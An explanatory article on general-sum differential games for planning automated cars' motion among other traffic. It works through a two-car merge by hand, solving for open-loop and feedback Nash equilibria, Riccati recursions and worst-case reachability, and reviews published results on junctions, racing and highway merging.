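# Differential games for interacting vehicles: solving the two-car case, why more cars make equilibria intractable, and the approximations that make them computable

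## How two cars become players in a differential game

A differential game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who control a shared system in continuous time, such as a market, an aerial pursuit or a stretch of motorway. Each tries to minimize their own cost. A differential equation links the decision-makers by giving the system's rate of change at each moment as a function of its current state and all their actions. Mathematicians developed the theory in the 1950s to study pursuit and evasion, and over the past decade engineers have used it to plan the motion of automated cars among other traffic.

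Two cars at a merge play a small differential game. One is on the ramp and the other is in the main lane, and they will reach the merge point at about the same time. The ramp driver does best to go ahead if the main-lane driver eases off, but to drop in behind if the main-lane driver speeds up. The main-lane driver's best move likewise depends on what the ramp driver does. Neither can work out a best move without predicting the other's, which depends in turn on the other driver's prediction of the first.

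Not every meeting of cars has this structure. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition in which road users interact when the possibility that both intend to occupy the same space at the same time seems to influence their behavior. Two drivers on different arms of an intersection, one facing green and the other red, do not interact in this sense, because the light determines who goes first. On an ordinary ramp, the drivers have to work out the order themselves.

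*Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) calls on-ramp merging a classic setting for two-player models, since the ramp runs out and often only one other car matters. Its example is a payoff table in which car A yields or accelerates and car B merges early or late. A receives 2 or 5 for yielding and 1 or 3 for accelerating, depending on what B does. A should yield in either case, so its choice requires no strategic reasoning, though Lin and Tian note that such dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. A more basic limit is that the table allows only four outcomes, whereas drivers adjust speed and steering continuously over several seconds, and each sees the other adjusting. A differential game models this continuous interaction.

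### Planning around a prediction

Most automated-driving systems handle the other car in two stages. A prediction module forecasts where it will go, and a planner then picks a path for the system's own car, the ego vehicle, that avoids the forecast path. This separation makes each module easier to design and test, as Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*. It also leaves only one decision-maker in the planning problem, and engineers have fast methods for solving problems of that kind.

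Planning around a fixed forecast fails at a merge because the forecast ignores the ego vehicle's influence on other cars. *ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2021) describes such planners as treating other cars as "immutable obstacles". When the forecast shows no gap in traffic, every path into the lane looks unsafe and the car stops trying to merge, a failure that roboticists call the frozen robot problem. In the paper's simulation of a crowded highway, a planner without game theory had to slow sharply and wait for three cars to pass, while the game-based planner merged between two of them with little disturbance to the traffic. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the same caution to a built-in assumption that the ego vehicle will give way. Human drivers don't assume this, and may edge towards the next lane so that the car behind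 will open a gap.

The opposite error is also possible. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* that a planner may drive dangerously if it trusts a forecast that a pedestrian will get out of the way.

The practical benefit of a game-theoretic treatment is less clear than these examples suggest. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues tested three planners that combine prediction with planning, giving them learned predictions, perfect predictions and no predictions. Perfect predictions did not lead to better driving, and they attributed much of the problem to the poor candidate paths that learned planners generate. One of the three, GameFormer, has a game-theoretic design, so that design alone evidently does not solve the problem. However, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues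 (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, added an approximate equilibrium search to a good predictor and a good generator of candidate paths, and improved on the best existing planners by 11% in highly interactive lane changes. They concede that simple rule-based planners are nearly perfect in routine traffic and that developers have been slow to adopt game-theoretic ones. The case for game-theoretic planning therefore rests on dense traffic, where merges and lane changes require one driver to influence how another drives.

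### From pursuit to partial conflict

The theory of differential games began with the problem of how a missile should chase an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs was a mathematician at the RAND Corporation from 1948 to 1954, when it worked largely on military problems for the US Air Force. His colleagues kept proposing pursuit schemes and discarding them because some evasive manoeuvre defeated each one. According to MacTutor's biography *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, Isaacs saw that nobody could say how best to pursue without also asking how best to evade.

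Rufus Isaacs set out the basic ideas in a RAND paper of November 1951, *Games of Pursuit* (Breitner, 2003, *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*). In one of its problems, a driver in a large, empty parking lot tries to run down a pedestrian, who can survive only by evading the car until rescue comes. Isaacs coined the term "differential game" in the same year, gave the formal definition in a 1954 memorandum, *Differential Games II*, and published the whole theory as a book in 1965.

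All of this work at RAND concerned two players in a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. In the preface to the book, which MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games* reprints, Isaacs also mentions an investigation of collision avoidance between ships and between aircraft, prompted by a series of disasters. The two players in that problem cooperate, and he found that the same mathematics applied once both were maximising the same quantity. He left the subject out of the book for lack of space.

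Drivers compete for position but share an interest in not crashing, so their interests conflict only in part. A game with this kind of partial conflict is now usually called a general-sum game. The theory of such differential games dates from 1969, when *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr, 1969), a Harvard technical report, and the accompanying journal article, *Nonzero-sum differential games* (Starr and Ho, 1969), allowed any number of players, each with a separate cost.

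The change brought difficulties that zero-sum games do not have. Starr illustrates them with two people who prefer different events but would rather attend either one together than go alone. Going together to either event is stable, but if both hold out for their favourite, they end up apart. Similarly, two drivers at a merge would each like to go first, but both prefer either order to a collision. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same costs, and players lose nothing by choosing strategies from different equilibria. Neither is guaranteed in a general-sum game, and it is not even settled what counts as a solution. Starr and Ho discuss three candidates: the Nash equilibrium; the minimax strategy, which guards a player against the worst the others could do; and the noninferior set, which contains the outcomes that cannot be improved for one player without harming another.

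### States, controls and costs

To write a merge as a differential game, the modeller first chooses a state, the list of numbers that describes all the cars at one moment: positions, headings, speeds. Starr's test for whether the list is long enough is that, together with all future inputs, it must suffice to predict the future. Next come the controls, the quantities a player sets at each moment, typically acceleration and steering. With x for the state and uA and uB for the two drivers' controls, the joint dynamics are

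ẋ = f(t, x, uA, uB), starting from a known x(0),

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. Each driver i then has a cost, the total to be made as small as possible over a horizon of T seconds:

Ji = ∫ gi(t, x, uA, uB) dt from 0 to T, plus Ki(x(T)).

The running cost gi accumulates as the cars drive, and the optional terminal cost Ki depends on where they end up. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, list the terms other fields use for the same objects. A control engineer's cost is an AI researcher's reward, with the sign reversed, and a game theorist's payoff. A control law is called a policy in AI and a strategy in game theory.

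The modeller describes driving through the running cost. For a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made each car's running cost a weighted sum of the following terms.

| Term | Running cost |
|---|---|
| Lane centre | d², where d is the distance from the lane's centreline |
| Lane boundary | (d − half the lane width)² once the car is outside the lane, otherwise 0 |
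| Preferred speed | (v − preferred v)² |
| Speed bounds | squared excess above the upper bound or shortfall below the lower one |
| Proximity | (D − r)² when the distance r to another player is below a threshold D, otherwise 0 |
| Input | weighted squares of acceleration and steering rate |

For a merge, these terms cover progress (preferred speed), comfort (control input), lane keeping and collision. Their weights determine the driving style. For example, a high weight on speed and a low weight on proximity produce an impatient driver. The basic theory assumes that every player knows everyone's weights, but on a real road a planner can only estimate other drivers' weights from their behaviour.

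Only the proximity term involves the other car. Pressing the accelerator in car A doesn't physically affect car B, so the full dynamics of the two cars are two separate sets of equations stacked together. The cars interact through their costs or through a constraint.

Each car's engine, brakes and tyres limit only that car's controls. The no-collision rule, which requires the distance between the cars to stay above some minimum at every moment, constrains both players. Each driver then chooses a control that minimises Ji, subject to the dynamics, that car's own limits and the shared rule, while the other driver solves the corresponding problem.

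### What a player can do, and what counts as a solution

A strategy specifies how a player will act over the whole horizon. An open-loop strategy is a plan fixed in advance as a function of time, such as accelerating gently for two seconds and then holding speed. A feedback strategy is a rule that gives the control for every time and state, so the driver reacts to what happens.

With a single decision-maker and no surprises, open-loop and feedback solutions lead to the same drive. Starr shows that in a general-sum game they usually do not, even when nothing unexpected happens. If B follows a feedback rule and eases off whenever A pulls ahead, A has an extra reason to pull ahead, because doing so changes B's behaviour. A has no such reason if B follows an open-loop plan, which is already set. Starr traces the difference to a single term in the equilibrium conditions, which describes how one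 player's reaction to a disturbance affects the other's cost. The term vanishes when there is only one player and also in two-player zero-sum games, which is why theorists trained on those problems could overlook it.

The solution concept that most work on traffic uses is the Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing their own alone. Writing γA and γB for the strategies and a star for the equilibrium ones, the condition for driver A is

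JA(γA*, γB*) ≤ JA(γA, γB*) for every strategy γA open to A,

and driver B has the matching one. Starr warns against calling such a point optimal. It is almost always possible for all players to do better together, if only they could trust each other to stick to the arrangement.

A shared no-collision rule slightly complicates the definition of a Nash equilibrium, because the moves open to A now depend on what B does. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another strategy that is still permitted, given what the others are doing. In a local equilibrium, no player can gain by making a small change, though a large one might help. For example, a driver who has settled in behind another car would gain nothing from slightly more speed but would gain by accelerating hard and passing. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues look for local solutions because finding a global Nash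 equilibrium is in general computationally intractable.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the players have unequal roles. The leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response. Le Cleac'h and colleagues prefer the Nash equilibrium for traffic, where the cars have equal roles, and report that Nash with open-loop strategies produced more natural driving.

A player's value function gives the cost that player will still incur from any state and time if everyone plays their equilibrium strategies from there on. A game with several equilibria has a separate set of value functions for each. A linear-quadratic game has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Starr and Ho showed that it can be solved through ordinary matrix differential equations, which is why the field uses it so widely. In a potential game, a single function captures every player's incentive to deviate, so minimising that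 function yields an equilibrium. In the simplest case, all players have the same cost, and the game reduces to one ordinary minimisation problem.

### Choosing the model

The choices that most affect the resulting problem are how to describe a car, how to rule out collisions, and how far ahead to look.

The cheapest description of a car is a point mass with a position, a velocity and an acceleration that the driver chooses. Along a single lane that takes two numbers per car, and the equations are linear. When the road fixes the path and the drivers decide only who goes first, this is often enough. In two dimensions, though, a point mass can slide sideways, which a car cannot. The bicycle model prevents this by merging each pair of wheels into one. In the version that Fridovich-Keil and colleagues use, with position (px, py), heading θ, front-wheel angle φ, speed v and distance L between the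 axles,

ṗx = v cos θ, ṗy = v sin θ, θ̇ = v tan φ / L, φ̇ = ψ, v̇ = a,

and the driver chooses the steering rate ψ and the acceleration a. The heading changes in proportion to speed, so a stationary car cannot turn. The price is five state numbers per car, ten for a pair, and equations full of sines and tangents that no longer fit the linear-quadratic mould.

A point-mass model is a sensible start for studying which car goes first, but it may give the wrong answer about whether a car can swing into a gap, because it ignores the room a car needs to turn. This limit can decide the outcome, as in Isaacs's parking-lot game, where the car is faster than the pedestrian and would always catch him if it could turn on the spot. The pedestrian has a chance only because the car needs room to turn.

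A game can handle collisions with a soft penalty or a hard constraint. The proximity term in the table is a soft penalty. It is smooth enough for gradient-based solvers and always gives an answer, even when two cars start too close together, but it discourages closeness without forbidding it. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested a game in which three people swap places in a narrow hallway while trying to keep 1 m apart. From 500 random starting strategies, five runs converged to solutions in which players came within half a metre of each other. Raising the penalty's weight helps only up to a point. Le Cleac'h and colleagues object that very large penalties make the equations ill-conditioned, so that small numerical errors grow, and that a penalty still trades safety against efficiency.

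Their own solver treats the no-collision rule as a hard constraint. This represents the rule directly, but it turns the game into a generalised Nash problem, and there may be no permitted plan at all, for instance just after another car has cut in. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues more crudely use one fixed penalty for a collision and another for coming too close. This cost jumps, so it has no useful gradient, but their planner doesn't need one because it only re-ranks a finite list of candidate paths.

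The horizon is usually a few seconds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues used 5 s for the intersection and 10 s for the hallway. If the horizon is shorter than the time left on the ramp, the planner doesn't account for the end of the ramp and may delay the merge until too late. A terminal cost can account for what happens beyond the horizon, if the modeller can guess a suitable one. A longer horizon adds computation and relies more on the assumption that the other driver's aims are modelled correctly.

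The common compromise is a receding horizon, in which a car plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first moment of the plan, then plans again from the cars' new positions. In a hardware test, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues had a small robot cross a room with two people in it, planning over 10 s and replanning every 0.25 s. When one participant turned sharply, contrary to the plan, the robot changed its path to keep clear. Replanning lets a car respond to events even when its plans are open-loop, although each plan is still computed on the assumption that the other cars will keep to theirs.

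### From continuous time to steps

Computers solve these games in steps. The usual device is the zero-order hold: each driver picks a control at the start of an interval of length Δ and holds it until the next. For a point mass at position s with speed v and acceleration a, the motion over one interval is then exact arithmetic:

s' = s + vΔ + ½aΔ², v' = v + aΔ.

The bicycle model generally has no such formula, so a numerical integration routine computes the next state instead. Either way, the differential equation becomes a rule that gives the state at step k + 1 from the state and controls at step k, and the cost integral becomes a sum in which each step contributes roughly gi × Δ. Le Cleac'h and colleagues write their problem in this form from the start and call it a dynamic game, the general name for games that unfold over time.

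With Δ = 0.1 s, the value in the experiments of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, a 5 s horizon has 50 steps. If two cars with two controls each use open-loop plans, they have 200 numbers to choose in total. Longer steps would reduce that number, but a solver that tests for collisions only at the steps could then let one car pass through another. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap changes by 5 m in a half-second step, which is more than the length of most cars, compared with 1 m in a 0.1 s step.

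Sampling also changes the game slightly, because a driver who holds a control for a whole interval cannot react within it. Starr lists games in which players observe the state only at discrete times as a separate case from continuous feedback. With intervals of a tenth of a second, shorter than any human driver's reaction time, the difference hardly matters for traffic.

### A merge with one decision each

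Shrink the merge until each driver decides only once. Car A leads car B by x = 2 m shortly before the lanes join, and each driver wants to be 4 m ahead. For one second, each picks an extra speed u in metres per second, which may be negative. An extra metre per second held for one second is one metre, so the new lead is

x' = 2 + uA − uB.

A would like x' to be 4 and B would like it to be −4. Changing speed is uncomfortable, and the costs are

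JA = (x' − 4)² + 2uA²

JB = (x' + 4)² + 2uB².

The first term in each cost represents progress and the second represents comfort. The weight of 2 means that one extra metre per second is penalised as much as missing the desired lead by about 1.4 m. The dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, so this is a linear-quadratic game. Its state is the single number x, which makes it small enough to check by hand.

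| Choices | New lead x' | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold speed: uA = 0, uB = 0 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Both add 1 m/s: uA = 1, uB = 1 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
| A plans on B holding speed: uA = 2/3, uB = 0 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 44.44 |
| B plans on A holding speed: uA = 0, uB = 2 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Both of those plans at once: uA = 2/3, uB = 2 | 0.67 | 12 | 29.78 |

The first two rows show why the game is general-sum. When both drivers speed up by the same amount, the lead doesn't change and both are worse off, so they have a shared interest in not racing even though they disagree about who should go first.

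The last three rows show the predict-then-plan approach. If A forecasts that B will hold speed, A minimises its cost by adding 2/3 m/s and expects a cost of 2.67. If B makes the same forecast about A, B adds 2 m/s and expects a cost of 24. When both carry out these plans, A's cost is 12 and B's is 29.78. Both forecasts were wrong because the other driver was planning too. The outcome is also unstable, since A could have reduced its cost to 10.67 by adding 4/3 m/s in response to B's 2 m/s. An equilibrium is a pair of speeds at which neither driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own speed, and finding it means solving both minimisations together.

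The example has no collision term, so it treats a lead of zero, with the two cars side by side where the lanes join, like any other lead. Requiring the cars to end at least a car's length apart would split the possible leads into two separate ranges, one with A in front and one with B in front, and the drivers would have to settle on one. The example also leaves out steering, lanes and any limit on u. Because each driver moves only once, neither can respond to the other, so open-loop and feedback strategies are the same. They differ once the merge lasts two steps.

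## Solving the game for two cars

With one decision each, the merge takes only a little calculus to solve. Putting x' = 2 + uA − uB into the two costs gives

JA = (uA − uB − 2)² + 2uA²

JB = (uA − uB + 6)² + 2uB².

Whatever speed B chooses, A's cost is lowest where its slope with respect to uA is zero. The same holds for B's cost and uB. Setting both slopes to zero leaves two equations:

3uA − uB = 2

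3uB − uA = 6.

The first gives A's best response to any speed of B's, and the second gives B's best response to any speed of A's. Only uA = 1.5 and uB = 2.5 satisfy both, so this pair is the Nash equilibrium. The new lead is 1 m, and the costs are 13.5 for A and 37.5 for B.

At equilibrium, each driver predicts the other correctly, yet both do worse than when each wrongly expected the other to hold speed, and worse than if both had held speed. Together they add 4 m/s but change the lead by only 1 metre, because their efforts mostly cancel out.

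A single planner in charge of both cars would minimise the summed cost. The sum is lowest when A eases off by 2/3 m/s and B adds 2/3 m/s, which leaves a lead of 0.67 m and costs of 12 for A and 22.67 for B. Both drivers do better than at equilibrium, and the total falls from 51 to 34.67. But if B adds only 2/3 m/s, A's best reply is to speed up by 8/9 m/s, which cuts A's cost from 12 to 4.74. Similarly, if A eases off as planned, B can add 1.78 m/s and cut its cost from 22.67 to 18.96. Each driver therefore has a reason to break the plan unless something binds them both to it, such as a common controller for a fleet.

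### Open-loop plans: one costate for each driver

On the road, each driver has to choose a function of time. In the open-loop game, B's plan is a known curve that A's actions cannot change, so A faces an ordinary control problem with one decision-maker. The standard tool for such problems is Pontryagin's principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his students developed in Moscow in the 1950s. Solving the open-loop game requires applying the principle once for each driver.

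The principle puts a price on the state. Driver i's costate λi(t) has one entry for each state number, and the entry measures how much the driver's remaining cost would rise if that number were slightly larger at time t and all the plans stayed the same. The Hamiltonian adds the running cost to the price of the direction in which the state is moving:

Hi = gi(t, x, uA, uB) + λi · f(t, x, uA, uB).

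An open-loop equilibrium has to meet three conditions:

1. The state follows ẋ = f from the known x(0).
2. Each costate follows λ̇i = −∂Hi/∂x and ends at λi(T) = ∂Ki/∂x, the slope of the terminal cost.
3. At every moment, driver i's control minimises Hi, with the other driver's control held fixed.

The first condition starts from known values at time 0 and the second from known values at time T, so the system is a two-point boundary value problem, which a single integration from one end to the other can't solve. Two cars on the bicycle model have ten state variables, so the system has 30 differential equations, ten for the state and ten for each driver's costate. The shooting method, a common way to solve it, guesses the costates at time 0, integrates forward, and corrects the guess until the costates at time T match their required values.

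For the merge, the equations are short enough to solve by hand. Let the lead change continuously over the one second, ẋ = uA − uB, with comfort cost 2u² per second. Then HA = 2uA² + λA(uA − uB). The lead x does not appear in HA, so A's costate stays constant at its final value, 2(x(1) − 4). Minimising HA gives uA = −λA/4 = (4 − x(1))/2, and the same steps for B give uB = (4 + x(1))/2. The lead therefore shrinks at a steady x(1) metres per second. Since it starts at 2 m, x(1) = 2 − x(1), so x(1) = 1 m. The speeds are again 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second. Letting the drivers vary their speeds gives the same result because neither gets new information during the merge, and a steady speed minimises a squared comfort cost.

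Pontryagin's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a solution to them is only a candidate equilibrium. Where cars can pass in either order, there may be one candidate for each order, and the solver will find whichever is closer to its first guess. Zhang, Ghimire and colleagues (2025) solved thousands of two-vehicle problems this way in *Parametric Value Approximation for General-sum Differential Games with State Constraints*, and they name multiple equilibria as one reason the solver may fail to converge.

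### A junction without traffic lights

Hang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Driving Conflict Resolution of Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, applied the open-loop method to automated cars at a multi-lane junction. Each car uses a simplified bicycle model with four state numbers, and chooses its acceleration and front-wheel angle. A single number κ between 0 and 1, the car's aggressiveness, sets its running cost:

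(1 − κ) × safety cost + κ × efficiency cost.

The efficiency cost is the squared gap between the car's speed and the maximum speed. The safety cost has a lane-keeping term and two terms based on time. The first time-based term grows as the car closes on the vehicle ahead. The second applies to cars on crossing paths and is proportional to 1/(Δ² + ε), where Δ is the difference between their arrival times at the crossing point and ε is a small constant. This term falls as the arrival times move apart, whichever car is first, so it has two low-cost regions, one for each order of passing. The cars' positions, speeds and aggressiveness determine which order results.

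To avoid solving the full boundary value problem, Hang and colleagues treat the influence of one car on the other as a small disturbance. Each car first plans as if it were alone. A series of linear-quadratic problems then corrects the plans, and the corrections converged after about five rounds. This expansion is strictly valid only for weakly coupled players, and two cars heading for the same point at the same time are probably not weakly coupled. The games are pairwise. A car plays against another only when a risk score at their predicted meeting point exceeds a threshold, and otherwise plans alone.

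The algorithm ran on real-time control hardware connected to a simulated junction. In the first test, three cars all turned left. With aggressiveness κ = 0.5 for every car, the second and third slowed to let the first go, and the minimum time to collision between the first two was 3.71 s. When the second and third had κ = 0.2, they braked early and the minimum rose to 43.62 s. With the first two cars at 0.8 and 0.9, the minimum fell to 0.80 s in a version of the game where one car leads and the other follows. In a test with five cars, a left-turning car with κ = 0.85 swung into the middle lane to get round a slower one, but with κ = 0.2 it stayed behind. Each decision took 0.0116 s on average, compared with 0.0226 s without the risk threshold.

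Open-loop games between two cars can thus run in real time, at least in this approximate form. The tests are weaker evidence about safety in mixed traffic, because every car ran the same algorithm and none had a human driver. Two impatient cars also came within a second of colliding, because the cost discouraged closeness but did not forbid it.

### Feedback rules: working backwards from the end

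Both drivers now check the lead again half a second into the merge. Each chooses a speed for the first half, as before, and a rule that sets the speed for the second half based on y, the lead at that point. Holding a speed u for half a second adds a discomfort penalty of u².

Solving a feedback game starts at the end. From a halfway lead of y, the same calculus as before gives the rules

uA = 2 − y/3 and uB = 2 + y/3.

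The costs still to come are

VA(y) = (5/9)(6 − y)² and VB(y) = (5/9)(6 + y)².

In the first half, A minimises uA² + VA(y) and B minimises uB² + VB(y), where VA and VB are these two value functions and y = 2 + ½(uA − uB) is the lead at the end of that half. The solution is 1.23 m/s for A and 2.10 m/s for B, which reduces the lead to 1.57 m. The rules then give speeds of 1.48 m/s for A and 2.52 m/s for B in the second half, so the final lead is 1.04 m. The costs are 12.44 for A and 36.21 for B.

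The speeds in this merge differ from the open-loop ones even though nothing unexpected happened. If A gains an extra metre by the halfway point and B is following an open-loop plan, A keeps all of it. If B is instead following the rule uB = 2 + y/3, B drives a third of a metre per second faster for the remaining half-second and recovers a sixth of a metre. Early effort therefore gains A less ground than it would against an open-loop plan, and by symmetry the same is true for B. Both push less hard at first, and both do better on their own objectives. Against a driver who eases off when overtaken, the effect is reversed.

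If B held its speed whatever happened, A would add 2/3 m/s throughout, whether it fixed a plan in advance or followed a rule, because it would have no reaction to allow for. A fixed plan and a rule also give the same result for any single planner without disturbances.

With shorter and shorter intervals, the backward calculation turns into a pair of partial differential equations, the Hamilton–Jacobi equations, one for each driver i:

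−∂Vi/∂t = minimum over ui of [ gi + ∇Vi · f ], with Vi(T, x) = Ki(x).

The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost shrinks as time passes. The right side adds the driver's current cost to the change in future cost as the state moves, where ∇Vi holds the slopes of Vi with respect to each state number. The driver's best control is the one that achieves the minimum, so solving for V also yields the feedback rule. The two equations are coupled because f contains both controls. A's equation contains B's control, which depends on the slope of VB, and B's equation contains A's control, which depends on the slope of VA, so neither equation can be solved before the other.

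Adams, Cullen and Alpcan point out in *Physics-Informed Learning for Multiplayer Differential Games* (2026) that value functions in general have no continuous derivative, so the equations can't hold everywhere in the ordinary sense. A kink appears, for example, at a state where a driver is indifferent between going ahead and dropping back. Mathematicians use a weaker notion of solution, the viscosity solution, which allows kinks while still picking out the right function.

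The direct numerical method stores V on a grid covering all states and steps backwards from time T, but the grid quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. With 50 points per variable, six variables need about 16 billion points and ten need almost 10¹⁷. Zhang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. Two cars on the bicycle model already exceed that limit, and each additional car multiplies the number of points again.

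### Linear-quadratic games and coupled Riccati equations

The linear-quadratic case needs no grid because each value function Vi is quadratic in the state at every time, so the solver has to find only its coefficients.

In the merge, write VA = pA x² + (terms in x and a constant) and VB likewise. Putting these into the Hamilton–Jacobi equations and collecting the x² terms gives

ṗA = ½pA² + pA pB

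ṗB = ½pB² + pA pB,

with pA = pB = 1 at the end of the second. These are coupled Riccati equations, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who studied their single-variable form. A driver alone on the road would have only the ½pA² term. The product pA pB stands for the other driver's reaction. Because the example is symmetric, the two coefficients are equal, and solving backwards gives p = 1/(1 + 1.5τ), where τ is the time remaining. Two further equations of the same kind determine the x terms and the constants.

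| Solution of the one-second merge | uA, uB at the start | uA, uB at the end | Final lead | JA | JB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop Nash | 1.50, 2.50 | 1.50, 2.50 | 1.00 | 13.50 | 37.50 |
| Feedback Nash, one look halfway | 1.23, 2.10 | 1.48, 2.52 | 1.04 | 12.44 | 36.21 |
| Feedback Nash, continuous | 1.07, 1.87 | 1.46, 2.54 | 1.09 | 11.53 | 35.10 |
| Lowest summed cost | −0.67, 0.67 | −0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 | 12.00 | 22.67 |

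The drivers race less the more often they look, but B still does far worse than under the joint plan. With continuous feedback, A does slightly better than under the joint plan, which requires A to give way to improve the combined outcome.

For real cars the coefficients are matrices, and a computer works in time steps. Rowold, Langmann and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames*, give the recursion for any number of players. For two cars with dynamics x' = F x + GA uA + GB uB, state cost matrices QA and QB, and control cost matrices RA and RB, each backward step solves

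(RA + GAᵀPA GA) KA + GAᵀPA GB KB = GAᵀPA F

(RB + GBᵀPB GB) KB + GBᵀPB GA KA = GBᵀPB F

for the gains KA and KB. The feedback rules are then uA = −KA x and uB = −KB x, plus constants that come from a similar linear system. The old PA gives way to QA + KAᵀRA KA + MᵀPA M, where M = F − GA KA − GB KB describes how the state moves when both cars follow their rules, and PB changes in the same way. With the numbers of the half-second merge (F = 1, GA = ½, GB = −½, RA = RB = 1, PA = PB = 1, no state cost before the end), the equations give KA = 1/3 and KB = −1/3, and PA becomes 5/9, as in the value function above.

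Each step requires solving one small system of linear equations, so a 50-step horizon requires solving 50. The solution is a rule that gives each car's action in every state, rather than a single path. The open-loop equilibrium has its own matrix recursion, which Rowold and colleagues also give.

A quadratic cost cannot express some features of driving. A penalty for closeness should peak when the cars are side by side and fade to zero as they separate, but a quadratic that peaks at zero lead keeps falling, so it rewards the drivers for moving ever further apart. The standard linear-quadratic game also cannot include limits on speed or a hard no-collision rule. Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021), in *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, developed separate methods for linear-quadratic games with such constraints, because the plain recursion no longer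 applies. Solvers therefore most often use the linear-quadratic solution as a building block, applying it repeatedly to local approximations of a more realistic game.

### Plans or rules on the road

*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) treats open-loop and feedback play as two extremes of who observes what. Human drivers fall in between, since they watch each other but react late. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a feedback game in which each driver perceives the others after a delay. Fitted to recorded traffic, the game reproduced the paths of 819 vehicles with a mean position error of 1.00 m.

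Open-loop plans suit situations where neither car is trying to change what the other does, such as when two cars already agree on who goes first and only need to keep their distance. They take less computation than feedback rules, and frequent replanning partly makes up for their failure to account for the other car's reactions. Feedback rules are better for moves meant to provoke a response, as when a driver edges towards a lane to open a gap. Laine and colleagues prefer feedback equilibria for the same reason, since they let players anticipate and account for each other's reactions.

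Racing shows the difference most clearly, because blocking a car works only if that car reacts. Rowold and colleagues simulated a leader travelling at 30 m/s and a rival that started 50 m behind it at 40 m/s. The rival planned on the assumption that the leader would hold a constant speed. When the rival weighted collisions ten times as heavily as the leader did, it took an average of 9.30 s to pass a leader that used the same predict-then-plan method, 10.90 s to pass one with an open-loop game plan, and 14.42 s to pass one with a feedback solution. In one run, the open-loop leader moved aside and the feedback leader blocked. The feedback leader also took more risk, colliding in 6.72% of the 260 runs, compared with 0.39% for the open-loop leader.

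Mixing open-loop and feedback solutions can cause collisions. In simulations by Rowold and colleagues, there were none when both cars used open-loop plans or both used feedback. With equal collision weights, an open-loop leader and a feedback rival collided in 10.55% of runs, because each car planned for the wrong kind of opponent. The simulations covered only a straight piece of track, and Rowold and colleagues decline to say which kind of solution is better in general. In ordinary traffic, a planner's designer cannot know in advance which assumption the next driver will fit, so choosing between open-loop plans and feedback rules means guessing how other people will drive.

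### The other driver as adversary

One way to avoid guessing the other driver's aims is to assume the worst. If B's only goal is to cause a collision and A's only goal is to prevent one, the game is zero-sum, so VB = −VA and the two Hamilton–Jacobi equations reduce to one. The distinction between plans and rules also largely disappears. In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, open-loop and feedback equilibria produce the same trajectories when both are unique (*More Information is Not Always Better*, 2025).

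Safety engineers use this version to compute which situations are already lost. Li, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation*, set out the standard form. Let ℓ(x) be the distance between the cars minus the distance that counts as a collision. V(x, t) is the smallest ℓ that will occur between now and time T if A steers to make it as large as possible and B steers to make it as small as possible. Where V is zero or less, B can force a collision whatever A does, and the set of all such states is the backward reachable tube. V solves

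min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x),

where H is the best that A can make of ∇V · f while B makes the worst of it. The first part is the Hamilton–Jacobi equation without a running cost. The second part prevents V from ever exceeding the present margin, so that a collision at any moment counts, and not just one at the end.

The simplest example is one car following another in a single lane. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s² but the follower only at 5 m/s². In the worst case, the leader brakes as hard as possible and stops in 25 m, while the follower needs 40 m. At these speeds, every gap shorter than 15 m therefore lies in the tube. With a longer gap, the follower can choose any acceleration, but at exactly 15 m it has to brake at full force if the leader does.

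If the model is right and the other car stays within its assumed physical limits, this approach guarantees that a car that starts outside the tube and follows the computed rule will not be hit within the horizon. The guarantee holds whatever the other driver intends, so it doesn't require an estimate of either driver's cost function.

The worst-case calculation is overcautious because it plans as if the other driver will try to crash, which almost no driver wants to do. On a two-lane road every oncoming car could swerve across the centre line, and at a merge the car alongside could steer into the ego vehicle. A planner that guards against this over its whole horizon will wait for a gap so large that no attack could reach it, which in dense traffic means not merging. Chiu, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2020), in *Encoding Defensive Driving as a Dynamic Nash Game*, call the resulting paths extremely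 conservative. They add that a zero-sum game describes only two players, or two groups that collude against each other, so it does not fit several drivers with aims of their own.

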